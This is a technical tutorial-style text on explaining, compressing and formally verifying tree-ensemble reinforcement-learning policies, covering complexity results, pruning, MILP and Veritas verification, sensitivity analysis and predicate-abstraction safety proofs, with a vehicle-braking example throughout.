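| Question about a decision | Single tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of feature values enough to fix the decision? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
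| What is the smallest number of features whose change can alter the decision? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of feature values that fixes the decision? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| If only these values are fixed, in what share of states does the decision stay the same? | polynomial time | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's Shapley value for the decision? | polynomial time | #P-hard |

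We saw in the previous section that at $d=5$ and $v=3.5$, it takes both the distance and the speed to fix the decision to brake. This answers the first three questions. For the fourth, if we fix only $d=5$ and treat all speeds from 0 to 5 as equally likely, the vehicle brakes in 40% of cases.

The class names describe how hard a problem is in the worst case. A "yes" answer to an NP problem has evidence that a program can check quickly, such as a changed state in which the vehicle no longer brakes. For a coNP problem, a "no" answer has such evidence. A #P problem involves counting the pieces of evidence. A $\Sigma_2^P$ problem has two layers, which here means deciding whether *there is* a small set of values that keeps the decision the same for *every* setting of the other features. "Complete" means as hard as any problem in the class, and "hard" means at least that hard. Under standard assumptions,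 no polynomial-time method exists for any of these complete or hard problems.

The last row concerns the decision itself, not the margin, which TreeSHAP can quickly divide among the input features. Bassan and colleagues study trees that vote, with or without weights. Voting is a special case of adding leaf values. For example, a tree with weight 2 that votes for braking has the leaf value [2, 0]. Their hardness results therefore also apply to additive policies.

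### Why small trees don't help

The proof of hardness turns a logical puzzle into an ensemble. In a simplified version, the state consists of on/off switches, and we have a list of alarm conditions, each specifying the settings of three switches, such as "1 on, 2 off, 5 on". We build one tree per condition, which gives [1, 0] if all three settings match and [0, 0] otherwise. One more tree always gives [0, 0.5]. The vehicle then brakes exactly when at least one alarm condition holds.

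When the policy brakes in some state, we can ask whether it would brake under every setting of the switches. This is the question in the first row of the table, with no values fixed. The answer is yes only if the alarm conditions together cover every setting, and deciding whether they do is a well-known coNP-complete problem. A method that answered the question quickly for every ensemble would also solve that problem quickly.

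No tree in this construction has more than four leaves. The difficulty comes from combining the trees, so limiting their size doesn't remove it. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions remain intractable even when each tree in the ensemble has constant size.

Limiting the *number* of trees does help. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, a program can go through the at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves, discard the impossible ones and add up the scores for the rest. This gives a list of boxes with known actions, from which a program can answer in polynomial time every question in the table except the third. That question, finding the smallest set of values that fixes a decision, is NP-hard even for one tree. But for a fixed number of trees, a program can find in polynomial time a set that fixes the decision and from which no value can be dropped.

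The polynomial's exponent is the number of trees, so the polynomial grows exponentially as trees are added. Three trees with 16 leaves each have 4,096 leaf combinations, but 20 such trees have about $10^{24}$. Bassan and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no method can keep the exponent from growing with the number of trees unless the number of leaves per tree is also limited.

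Linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, don't benefit in the same way. Even with only two of them, checking whether a set of values fixes the decision and finding the smallest change that alters it are both intractable. The proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. Roughly, one model tests whether the total is at least the target and the other tests whether it is at most the target, so both tests pass only if the total equals the target. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single tree, because its leaves already list all its cases.

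Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer, deeper trees if explanations matter. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each are easier to compute with because they have at most a billion combinations of leaves, while 100 trees with four leaves each have up to $1.6\times10^{60}$. If the trees are balanced, a person would also need to follow only about 30 tests per decision instead of 200. But to read the whole policy, they would have to read 3,000 leaves instead of 400.

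These are worst-case results, and they don't show that trained policies are hard to explain. The proofs use ensembles built to encode logical puzzles, whereas training produces trees that fit data and often test the same few variables. The results also describe how difficulty grows with size, so we can't use them to predict how long it would take to answer a question about a particular policy with 100 trees. But the first four questions have the same worst-case complexity for a single neural network as for a tree ensemble of unlimited size. On those questions, the results are a reason to prefer trees to networks only when the ensemble has few trees.

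### Training one small tree

Another way to get a readable policy is to train a single tree directly with PPO. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes such a method, which Marton and colleagues call SYMPOL. It stores a weight and a threshold for every variable at every test. To choose an action, it uses only the variable with the largest weight at each test and follows one branch, as in an ordinary tree. When computing the update, it treats these hard choices as if they were smooth so that the gradient can adjust the weights and thresholds.

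The trees start with 255 nodes and have 50.5 on average after the removal of redundant branches. Marton and colleagues compared their rewards with those of a neural network and of larger trees, averaging 291.6 nodes, that imitate a network:

| Task | SYMPOL | Imitation tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
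| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs with five test episodes each. The small trees roughly match the network on the first three tasks. On LunarLander they fall far short of a score of 200, the usual threshold for success.

The best evidence that small trees are useful comes from a grid puzzle in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. SYMPOL solved the puzzle when the lava and the goal were always in the same places during training. But its tree had no test for the goal, and showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and not to step into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new policy solved the varied puzzles. Policies they could not read failed in the same way, but they would have needed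 to run the right test to find the fault. In this case people did understand a whole policy, although they were experts and the policy was small.

### Pruning a large tree

It is also possible to start from a large imitation tree and cut it down, as in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. On hard tasks, much of the reward is lost before any pruning:

| Task | Neural teacher | Tree before pruning | Share kept |
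|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

The loss is probably due to the limit of 1,024 leaves. HalfCheetah and Walker2d require coordinated forces at several joints, and a tree needs many leaves to approximate forces that vary smoothly.

The most successful of the three pruning methods runs the policy, counts the visits to each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches, measuring the reward again after each batch. If the reward has fallen too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. These checks are needed because some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the reward.

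On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control, the full tree scored 236.5. The score fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32 leaves. Removing 84 leaves is unlikely to have improved the policy that much. Scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 90 to 160 for most tree sizes, so a good result at one size may be partly luck. Still, the 32-leaf result suggests that a tree small enough to read can land the spacecraft, and that SYMPOL's low score may be due to the difficulty of training rather than the size of its tree.

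Pruning by reward can also remove a leaf that makes a vehicle brake in a rare emergency. Such a leaf is rarely reached, and if the emergency doesn't arise during the test runs, removing the leaf doesn't lower the measured reward.

### Shrinking the ensemble itself

The compression method of Devos and colleagues adjusts the leaf values to make up for the trees and branches it removes. It often compresses ensembles 10 to 100 times more than competing methods, while aiming to lose less than 0.5 percentage points of performance on validation data. That limit is sensible for a classifier, but for a policy it carries the same risk as pruning by reward, because the few decisions that change could be important ones.

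A stricter approach shrinks the ensemble without changing any decision. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) removes trees and multiplies the leaf values of the remaining trees by new weights. One optimisation program searches for weights that keep as few trees as possible while preserving the decisions on a list of inputs. A second program then searches the whole input space for an input on which the decision has changed. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the first program runs again. The process ends when no such input exists, which proves that the smaller ensemble makes the same decision as the original on every input. The second search is hard in the worst case, but optimisation software can often complete it.

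Yajima and Matsui require the decisions to match only on inputs that resemble the data. In an example with two variables, exact pruning reduced 30 trees to 11, and their method reduced them to 4. If each tree had 16 leaves, 11 trees would have about $1.8\times10^{13}$ combinations of leaves, and 4 trees would have 65,536.

Under this guarantee, the smaller policy takes the same actions as the original, and so reaches the same states, as long as a run stays within the protected region. But the region leaves out a chosen share of inputs, which may include unusual and dangerous states. If that share is 1% of the states in a typical run, a run of 200 decisions would contain two unprotected states on average.

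### Converting the ensemble into one tree

Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, replace the ensemble with a single equivalent tree. Attaching the trees below one another, as described in the first section, also produces an equivalent tree, but it is usually larger than necessary. To find a smaller one, they use dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and reuses the answers.

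In the braking example, the thresholds, 4 and 6 for distance and 2 and 3 for speed, divide the states into a grid of nine cells. If the policy takes the same action throughout a box made of these cells, the smallest tree for that box is a single leaf. Otherwise, the program tries each threshold that cuts the box in two, adds up the sizes of the smallest trees for the two parts, and keeps the cut with the smallest total. It solves only 36 boxes and produces the tree with four leaves from the first section.

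A person can follow this tree with at most three tests and no addition. But its leaves hold actions instead of scores, so it no longer shows how close a decision was.

The method doesn't scale easily. With 300 thresholds spread evenly over eight variables, there are about $10^{23}$ boxes, so the program would have to skip almost all of them. The smallest equivalent tree may also be too large to read, because it has to reproduce all of the original policy's decisions, even in states that never occur.

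## How can a program prove what the policy will do across many states?

Someone checking the braking policy may only want to know whether the vehicle ever brakes when the obstacle is far away. Simulation can find examples, but no number of runs can prove that the vehicle never does this, because there are infinitely many states. A program can prove it by analyzing leaves instead of single states.

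The basic query is whether a given box contains a state in which the policy chooses action $a$. If there is only one other action, $b$, the program finds the largest margin of $a$ over $b$ in the box. If this margin is positive, the policy chooses $a$ in the state where it occurs. If it is negative, the policy never chooses $a$ in the box, and if it is 0, the answer depends on how the policy breaks ties. With more actions, all of $a$'s margins have to be positive in the same state, so the program maximises the smallest margin. If the policy chooses only among applicable actions, the sum must include the penalty trees.

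### A quick bound

The largest margin can be hard to compute, but it is easy to find a number that it cannot exceed. Let $L_m(B)$ be the leaves of tree $m$ whose boxes overlap the box $B$. In every state $s$ in $B$,

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\le\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \max_{l\in L_m(B)}\bigl(\nu_l[a]-\nu_l[b]\bigr).$$

Each tree contributes the largest leaf margin that is still reachable, whether or not one state can reach all these leaves at once.

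For distances of 6 or more, Tree 1 contributes −2 to the margin of brake over go, Tree 2 at most +2 and Tree 3 −1. The margin is therefore at most −1, so the vehicle never brakes at these distances, whatever its speed. This should worry an auditor, because at $d=10$ and $v=5$, braking repeatedly would stop the vehicle at $d=1$. The policy chooses go instead, so the vehicle reaches $d=5$ at the same speed and collides on the next step. Proofs about whole sequences of steps need further methods, but this bound on single decisions already points to the problem.

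The same calculation with the smallest leaf margins can prove that the policy *always* chooses a particular action. For distances below 4, these margins sum to 3 − 1 − 1 = +1, so the vehicle always brakes.

For distances of 4 or more, the upper bound is −2 + 2 + 2 = +2, which does not show whether the vehicle brakes, so the program splits the box. The part with $d$ of 6 or more has a bound of −1, as before. The program splits the rest at a speed of 3. The bound is −1 below that speed. At speeds of 3 or more, only one leaf per tree is reachable, so the bound of +2 is the exact margin and the vehicle brakes.

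The first bound was exact here, but such a bound can be too high. Suppose we swap the two leaves of Tree 2, so it contributes +2 below a speed of 2 and −1 otherwise. The bound for distances of 4 or more is still +2, but it now adds a leaf for speeds below 2 to a leaf for speeds of at least 3, and no state reaches both. The true maximum is −1, so the altered policy never brakes at those distances.

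### Why the exact answer is hard

Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that verifies a single tree in linear time. Ensembles are harder because the best leaf of one tree can rule out the best leaf of another. Chen and colleagues treat this as a graph problem, in which each leaf is a point and two points are connected if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a state, so an output configuration is a set with one leaf from each tree in which every two leaves are connected. The program has to find the set with the largest total leaf value.

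The alarm conditions in the previous section show how hard such a proof can be. To find out whether that vehicle ever goes, a program has to decide whether any setting of the switches meets none of the conditions.

Deciding whether a limited change to an input can alter the class that a tree ensemble assigns to it is NP-complete. According to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph first proved this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). An auditor can check a "yes" answer by running the policy in the state found, but a "no" generally has no short proof, so the auditor must trust the solver or check a long record of its search.

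Trees of depth 1 are an exception when there are two actions. Each tree tests a single variable, so the margin is a sum of functions, one per variable, and the program can maximise each function separately.

### Encoding the query for a solver

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the problem into a *mixed-integer linear program*. This is a linear total to maximise under linear constraints, with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs are widely available. The encoding has three parts:

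- Each threshold gets an unknown that is 1 if the variable is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The braking policy needs four: $p_{d<4}$, $p_{d<6}$, $p_{v<2}$ and $p_{v<3}$. A distance below 4 is also below 6, so $p_{d<4}\le p_{d<6}$, and likewise $p_{v<2}\le p_{v<3}$.
- Each leaf gets an unknown between 0 and 1, and the unknowns of each tree's leaves add up to 1.
- At a test with unknown $p$, the leaves on the yes side add up to at most $p$ and those on the no side to at most $1-p$.

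Once the threshold unknowns are whole numbers, these constraints force exactly one leaf unknown per tree to equal 1. We maximise the sum of the leaf unknowns, each multiplied by its leaf margin. To restrict the search to distances of 4 or more, we set $p_{d<4}=0$. For more than two actions, we add an unknown $t$ that may not exceed any of the margins, and maximise $t$ instead.

The solver first ignores the whole-number restriction, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound. If an unknown comes out as a fraction, the solver sets it to 0 and to 1 in separate cases and drops any case whose upper bound is too low.

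This bound can be tighter than the sum of the best leaves. In the altered policy, let $p_{v<2}$ take a fractional value $p$. Tree 2 then contributes $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$. Tree 3's best leaf requires a speed of at least 3, so the unknown for that leaf is at most $1-p$, and the tree contributes at most $2(1-p)-p=2-3p$. With Tree 1's −2, the total is at most −1 for every $p$, so the solver proves that the vehicle never brakes there without trying any cases.

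Verifying a large ensemble usually requires checking many cases. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that one early verification method became 10 to 100 times slower with each extra level of tree depth.

### Searching the most promising leaves first

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos et al.) introduces Veritas, an algorithm designed for tree ensembles. It builds output configurations one tree at a time. A search state is a list of leaves, one from each of the first few trees, whose boxes all overlap. Veritas computes an upper bound for each search state by adding the margins of its leaves to the most that each remaining tree could contribute, counting only leaves that overlap all those in the list. It then extends the search state with the highest bound.

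For brake over go at distances of 4 or more, the search runs as follows:

| Leaves chosen | Margin so far | Most the other trees can add | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Tree 1: $d$ of 4 or more | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| then Tree 2: $v$ below 2 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| or Tree 2: $v$ of 2 or more | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| then Tree 3: $d$ of 6 or more | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| or Tree 3: $d$ below 6, $v$ below 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
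| or Tree 3: $d$ below 6, $v$ of 3 or more | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The last row is a complete configuration with the highest bound on the list. The bounds are never too low, so no other configuration can have a higher value, and Veritas never has to extend the search state with speeds below 2. For the altered policy, both choices in Tree 2 have a bound of −1. The search can stop before it chooses a leaf in Tree 3, because these bounds prove that the vehicle never brakes.

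If Veritas runs out of time, the highest bound on its list is still a valid upper limit on the margin. To get a lower limit, it multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor $\varepsilon$ below 1. The search then favours configurations that already cover more trees, so it quickly reaches a complete one. The margin of that configuration may not be the largest, but some state attains it, so the maximum is at least this high. If no leaf value is negative, which we can arrange by adding a constant to each tree, the true maximum is at most the value found divided by $\varepsilon$. Veritas raises $\varepsilon$ step by step, reusing its list. For our query, it can stop as soon as the lower limit is above 0 or the upper limit is below 0.

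Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with *MERGE*, Chen and colleagues' method. MERGE combines trees into groups, which tightens the bound, but each round of merging takes exponentially more computation than the last. In 12,600 bound calculations on images of handwritten digits, Veritas always produced the better bound. It reached MERGE's best bound faster in 98% of cases, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. But the better bounds improved the final result, a guaranteed minimum distance to the nearest misclassified image, in only 15.5% of cases.

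Another test used random queries on four other datasets, with ensembles of 25 to 500 trees and depths of 3 to 8. With 30 seconds per query, Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as MERGE. The gap between Veritas's upper and lower limits on the maximum was wider for larger and deeper ensembles.

Devos and colleagues did not run a mixed-integer solver. They relied on an earlier result from Chen and colleagues that MERGE was hundreds of times faster than one. The evidence that Veritas outperforms such solvers is therefore indirect and concerns the encoding and solvers of that time.

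### Checking every output configuration

Another approach is to list all the output configurations in the box and check each one. *VoTE*, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, goes through the trees in order and drops a combination of leaves as soon as their boxes no longer overlap. It can then check any property of the inputs and outputs, not just a maximum.

This works well with few variables. In one test, VoTE checked ensembles that used six inputs to predict whether two vehicles would collide. Around each of 3,000 test cases, it checked a small box in which each input could change by 5% of the unit scale. This took one second for 20 boosted trees of depth 5 and 42 minutes for a forest of 25 trees of depth 20. It took almost 15 hours for the same kind of forest trained on noisy data, which had longer branches.

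With the 784 pixels of a digit image as inputs, VoTE could list all configurations for up to four trees of depth 10. With five trees, it had not finished when the researchers stopped the run after 72 hours. When trees test different pixels, a leaf in one tree rarely rules out a leaf in another, so VoTE can discard few combinations.

The second version, from Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, computes the quick bound first. It splits the box along the leaves of one tree only if the bound is inconclusive, then repeats the process on each part. For a forest of 25 trees of depth 15 in the collision task, this cut the time from 1,637 seconds to 2. On the digits, it handled 50 trees of depth 10 even when every pixel could change slightly, but 75 such trees took longer than the seven-hour limit.

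The collision results also show that a forest can be right on a test case but wrong on nearby inputs. The forest with 20 trees of depth 20 was right in 94.2% of test cases, but it stayed correct throughout the surrounding box in only 29.5%. With a depth of 10, it was right in 90.4% of cases and stayed correct throughout the box in 48.9%.

A proof must also use the same arithmetic as the program that runs the policy. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the leaf values and then dividing by the number of trees can give a slightly different result from dividing each value first. VoTE therefore uses the same precision and order of operations as the libraries that trained the ensembles. For a policy, rounding matters most when two actions have nearly equal scores.

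### Can a change in one variable flip the choice?

*Sensitivity analysis* checks whether two states that differ only in chosen variables can lead to different actions. If the chosen variable is speed, the analysis shows whether a faulty speedometer could change the decision. In the braking example it could, but only when the distance is at least 4 but below 6.

The program now has to find a pair of states, which is hard even when the trees have depth 1. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard for trees of depth 3 or more. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to depth 1 using the *subset-sum* problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target.

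Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 8. Each number gets a switch and a tree that contributes the number if the switch is on and 0 otherwise. One more tree tests a separate switch and contributes −7.5 if it is on and −8.5 if it is off. Flipping this separate switch changes the sign of the margin only if the chosen numbers add up to 8, as 3 and 5 do. A fast method for sensitivity would therefore solve subset-sum.

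The same idea makes the original query hard for trees of depth 1 once there are three actions. We can set the leaf values so that $a$ beats $b$ only if the total is at least 8, and beats $c$ only if it is at most 8, so the policy chooses $a$ only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 8. But subset-sum is hard only when the numbers can be very large, so for depth 1 these results don't show that the query is hard when leaf values are rounded to a few digits.

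Varshney and colleagues' tool, *SViM*, makes two copies of the mixed-integer encoding, one for each state, and requires their threshold unknowns to agree for every variable that must stay the same. A leaf whose path tests only those variables must then have the same value in both copies, so it cancels out of the difference between the margins. Adding an explicit constraint on this difference, with the cancelled leaves left out, made the solver up to ten times faster.

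On 1,290 queries about two-class ensembles, SViM was on average about eight times as fast as the plain encoding and five times as fast as the tool of Ahmad and colleagues. It finished every query within an hour, while the plain encoding ran out of time on 153 and the tool of Ahmad and colleagues on 205. The ensembles with 800 trees had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and those with depth 8 had 60 trees, so none was as large as the 800 trees of depth 8 that Varshney and colleagues give as SViM's reach. As we saw earlier, a policy trained by boosting for a million steps could have nearly 4,900 trees.

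Varshney and colleagues also adapted Veritas to this task for ensembles with more than two classes, but it ran out of time on all but two queries. This may be because Veritas bounds the remaining trees separately for each state. A tree that tests none of the changing variables contributes equally to both states, but separate bounds can still allow a large difference between its two contributions.

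Solvers also tend to return unrealistic pairs of states. For digit images, one pair consisted of meaningless blobs. SViM can stay closer to the data by prioritizing pairs whose values are common in the data, treating the variables as independent, and by excluding boxes that contain no data points. Together, these methods reduced the average distance between the pairs and the nearest data from 0.57 to 0.17.

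For a policy, excluding boxes without data weakens any proof that no such pair exists, because the recorded states may come from a teacher or an earlier version of the policy, and the current policy can reach states that were never recorded. Preferring common values is safer because it changes only which pair the solver returns.

### How much of the state space is sensitive?

A single pair proves that a policy is sensitive but doesn't show how often this happens. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the affected parts of the state space with a tool called *XCount*. The ensemble's thresholds divide the state space into a grid of cells. A cell is sensitive if moving the chosen variables across a limited number of thresholds can change the ensemble's output by more than a given gap.

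This measures changes in the output, not in the action. The braking policy has nine cells, with these margins of brake over go:

| Distance | $v$ below 2 | $v$ from 2 to below 3 | $v$ of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | +1 | +4 | +7 |
| 4 to below 6 | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| 6 or more | −4 | −1 | −1 |

If the speed may cross one threshold and the gap is 2, eight of the nine cells are sensitive. But the action changes only between the middle-row cells with margins −1 and +2, so only those two cells are sensitive in a way that matters for a policy. Counting such cells would require comparing the signs of the margins.

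Each cell also counts once, regardless of its size or how often the policy visits it, so a count of 1% of cells doesn't mean that 1% of decisions are at risk.

XCount solves a separate problem for each pair of neighbouring settings of the chosen variables. It fixes those settings, removes the branches they rule out, and subtracts one version of the ensemble from the other. It represents the result as a decision diagram, a graph that merges identical branches so the program can count cells without listing them. The same cell can appear in several problems, so XCount uses random sampling to estimate the number of distinct cells. In the experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

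With 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per query, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 queries, while the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. XCount solved fewer than half of the queries with more than 400 thresholds. Counting is thus feasible only for much smaller ensembles than finding a single pair is.

### Are neural networks harder to verify?

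Methods for neural networks work similarly. In a *ReLU network*, each unit outputs 0 when its input is negative. Once we fix which units output 0, the scores are linear functions of the state, and a solver can find the largest margin by linear programming. But 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$ patterns of zero and nonzero outputs, so solvers compute bounds, discard patterns that cannot affect the answer, and try both cases for units the bounds leave undecided. A mixed-integer encoding needs a whole-number unknown for each undecided unit, while the encoding of a tree ensemble needs one for each distinct threshold.

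Trees are easier to verify than networks in two ways. Once a box lies within one leaf of each tree, its margin is a fixed number, whereas for a network we still have to solve a linear program after we have fixed whether each unit is active. The quick bound for trees ignores conflicts between leaves only when it adds up the trees, whereas similar errors in a network can grow from layer to layer. Suppose two units both output the speed, and a later unit takes the difference as its input. That input is always 0, and so is the unit's output. But a simple range calculation gives −5 to 5 for the input, and so passes a range of 0 to 5 to the next layer.

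Neural networks have an advantage when the aim is to find a bad state rather than prove that none exists, because their scores usually have a slope that a search can follow. The scores of a tree ensemble are flat inside each box.

Both problems are NP-complete in the worst case, and many inputs and large boxes make the search harder. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noted in 2019 that no established benchmark could be used to compare model types directly on both accuracy and verification. Their review of neural-network methods includes a successful proof for a collision-avoidance network with 300 units, so it was already possible to verify small networks.

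*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) states that exact verification is generally possible for trees, though it takes a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. Those networks are usually far larger than a controller needs, so this doesn't show that a tree policy is easier to verify than a small network that performs equally well.

Training can also make tree ensembles much easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* presents an algorithm that trains only *large-spread* ensembles, a restricted class for which a program can check in polynomial time how limited input changes affect the output.

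## Can it be proved that the policy never reaches an unsafe state?

If the vehicle in the braking example starts at $d=8$ and $v=3$, the policy chooses go, which takes the vehicle to $d=5$ and $v=4$. It then brakes and reaches $d=1$ and $v=2$, where it brakes again and hits the obstacle. Both decisions to brake were right, but they came too late. If the vehicle had braked at $d=8$, it would have reached $d=5$ with $v=1$ and could have stopped at $d=4$.

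In the previous section we proved that the vehicle always brakes at distances below 4. It does so in this run too, but braking doesn't prevent the collision, because the vehicle can already be moving too fast when it gets that close. To prove safety, a program has to follow the policy's decisions and the vehicle's movements together, through every possible run.

### Reach-avoid properties

A *reach-avoid property* specifies the start states, the unsafe states and the goal states. Jain and colleagues call a policy unsafe if some run from a start state reaches an unsafe state without first passing through a goal state, and safe otherwise.

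For the vehicle, suppose a run starts at a speed of 1 and any distance from 4 up to but not including 5. A collision is unsafe, and the goal is to stand still in front of the obstacle. The policy chooses go in all these start states, so the vehicle reaches a distance from 3 to below 4 with a speed of 2. Then it brakes and stops at a distance from 1 to below 2. The policy is therefore safe for this property. If we also allow a start at $d=5$, the policy is unsafe, because it chooses go twice and the vehicle reaches $d=2$ with a speed of 3 and collides.

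Despite the name, this definition doesn't require the policy to reach the goal, so a robot that rotates on the spot forever counts as safe. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues also require every run to reach the goal within a time limit.

An action with several possible outcomes is *non-deterministic*. For example, braking on a wet road might lower the speed by either 1 or 2. A policy is safe only if no combination of outcomes leads to an unsafe state. The probabilities of the outcomes don't matter here, so a policy counts as unsafe even if the chance of a collision is one in a million. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) extends the method described below to take probabilities into account for neural policies.

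### Policy predicate abstraction

The vehicle has infinitely many states, so a program can't check them one by one. But it can group them by *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the vehicle has collided". An *abstract state* is the set of all states that have the same answer for every predicate. With $n$ predicates there are at most $2^n$ abstract states, so the program can explore all of them even if runs have no maximum length.

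The program draws an arrow from one abstract state to another if the policy can make that move in one step from at least one of the states in the first. To find the arrows, it has to answer many *transition queries*. For abstract states $A$ and $B$ and an action $a$, a query asks whether there are a state $s$ in $A$ and a state $s'$ in $B$ such that

- the environment permits $a$ in $s$,
- $a$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$, and
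- the policy chooses $a$ in $s$.

Ordinary predicate abstraction leaves out the last condition, so it covers everything any policy could do. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann added this condition for neural networks in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* and called the result *policy predicate abstraction*. Jain and colleagues apply this method to tree ensembles.

Every real run follows a path of arrows. If no path leads from a start state to an unsafe state without passing through the goal, no real run does either, and the policy is safe. But some paths may match no real run, because one arrow may exist because of one state and the next arrow because of another. A path to an unsafe state can therefore be a false alarm, so when the program finds one, it looks for real states that follow it. If there are none, it adds predicates that rule out the path and starts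 again. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) introduced this refinement loop for neural policies in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

For the vehicle, we can begin with the predicates "start", "goal" and "collided" and call every remaining state "driving":

| Round | New predicates | Path to a collision | Why no real run follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start, goal, collided | start → driving → collided | after one step, the distance is at least 3 and the speed is 2 |
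| 2 | $d>v$ | start → driving with $d>v$ → driving with $d\le v$ → collided | after two steps, the vehicle is standing still |
| 3 | $d<4$, $v\le 2$ | none | |

In round 1, there is an arrow from "driving" to "collided" because of states such as $d=1$, $v=2$, which the vehicle never reaches from these start states. In round 2, there is an arrow between the two kinds of driving because going at $d=7$ and $v=3$ leads to $d=4$ and $v=4$. In round 3, every start state leads to the abstract state with $d>v$, $d<4$ and $v\le2$. The vehicle always brakes there and stops before the obstacle, which completes the proof. I chose these predicates by hand, but the refinement loop finds predicates automatically.

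Each query involves only one decision. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* contrasts this with *bounded model checking*, where a single query covers a whole sequence of decisions. For a policy with 20 trees and runs of 30 steps, that query would contain 30 copies of the ensemble, or 600 trees.

### Penalty trees

Jain and colleagues answer the queries with Veritas, the search algorithm from the previous section. The version they use can restrict its search only to a box, but transition queries also contain conditions that combine variables, such as $d>v$ or the rule that the next distance is $d-v$. They therefore add the variables of the next state as inputs and express the combined conditions as penalty trees.

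Take two variables $x$ and $y$ with whole-number values from 0 to 9. We want to know whether the policy ever chooses action $a$ in a state where $y-x=3$. Of the 100 combinations of values, 7 satisfy this condition and 93 violate it. For each violation, we add one tree to the ensemble. The tree for $x=1$, $y=3$, for instance, adds a penalty $\delta$ to the score of $a$ for exactly these values and 0 for all others. The penalty is

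$$\delta=Q_{\min}-Q_{\max},$$

where no action's score in the original ensemble is ever below $Q_{\min}$ or above $Q_{\max}$. We get these limits by adding up each tree's smallest and largest leaf values.

To see why this penalty is large enough, take a state $s$ that violates the condition. It matches exactly one of the 93 combinations, so the new score of $a$ is

$$Q(s,a)+\delta\;\le\;Q_{\max}+(Q_{\min}-Q_{\max})\;=\;Q_{\min}\;\le\;Q(s,b)$$

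for every other action $b$. Action $a$ therefore can't have a positive margin in $s$. In a state with $y-x=3$, all the new trees give 0 and the margins don't change. So $a$ has positive margins over all other actions somewhere in the new ensemble exactly if it has them in the original ensemble in a state with $y-x=3$. Several conditions work the same way, since each violated condition lowers the score of $a$ further.

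The proof assumes that a tie does not count as a win. In the braking example the limits are 0 and 7, so $\delta=-7$. At $d=3$ and $v=3$ the scores are [7, 0], and a penalty of −7 on braking turns them into [0, 0]. We used −8 in the first section to avoid this tie. But a query that accepts only positive margins misses states where the original scores tie and the policy's tie-breaking rule selects $a$. A safety proof must cover those states too, for example by using the larger penalty and counting ties as possible choices.

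The main drawback is the number of trees, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, because $r$ variables with $k$ values each have $k^r$ combinations. Four variables with ten values each have 10,000 combinations, though an equation rules out most of them. The policies in the experiments had at most 30 trees. Jain and colleagues consider this growth acceptable because the conditions in these queries usually involve few variables.

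Real-valued variables have too many values to list, so the program uses the ensemble's thresholds. Suppose the condition is $y-x=1$ and the only thresholds are 1.3 for $x$ and 2.4 for $y$. These thresholds divide the states into four cells. The cell with $x<1.3$ and $y\ge2.4$ contains no state that satisfies the condition, so the program adds a penalty tree for it. Each of the other three contains at least one such state. All states in a cell have the same scores, so if a solution lies in one of these three cells, the policy also chooses $a$ in a state from that cell that satisfies the condition.

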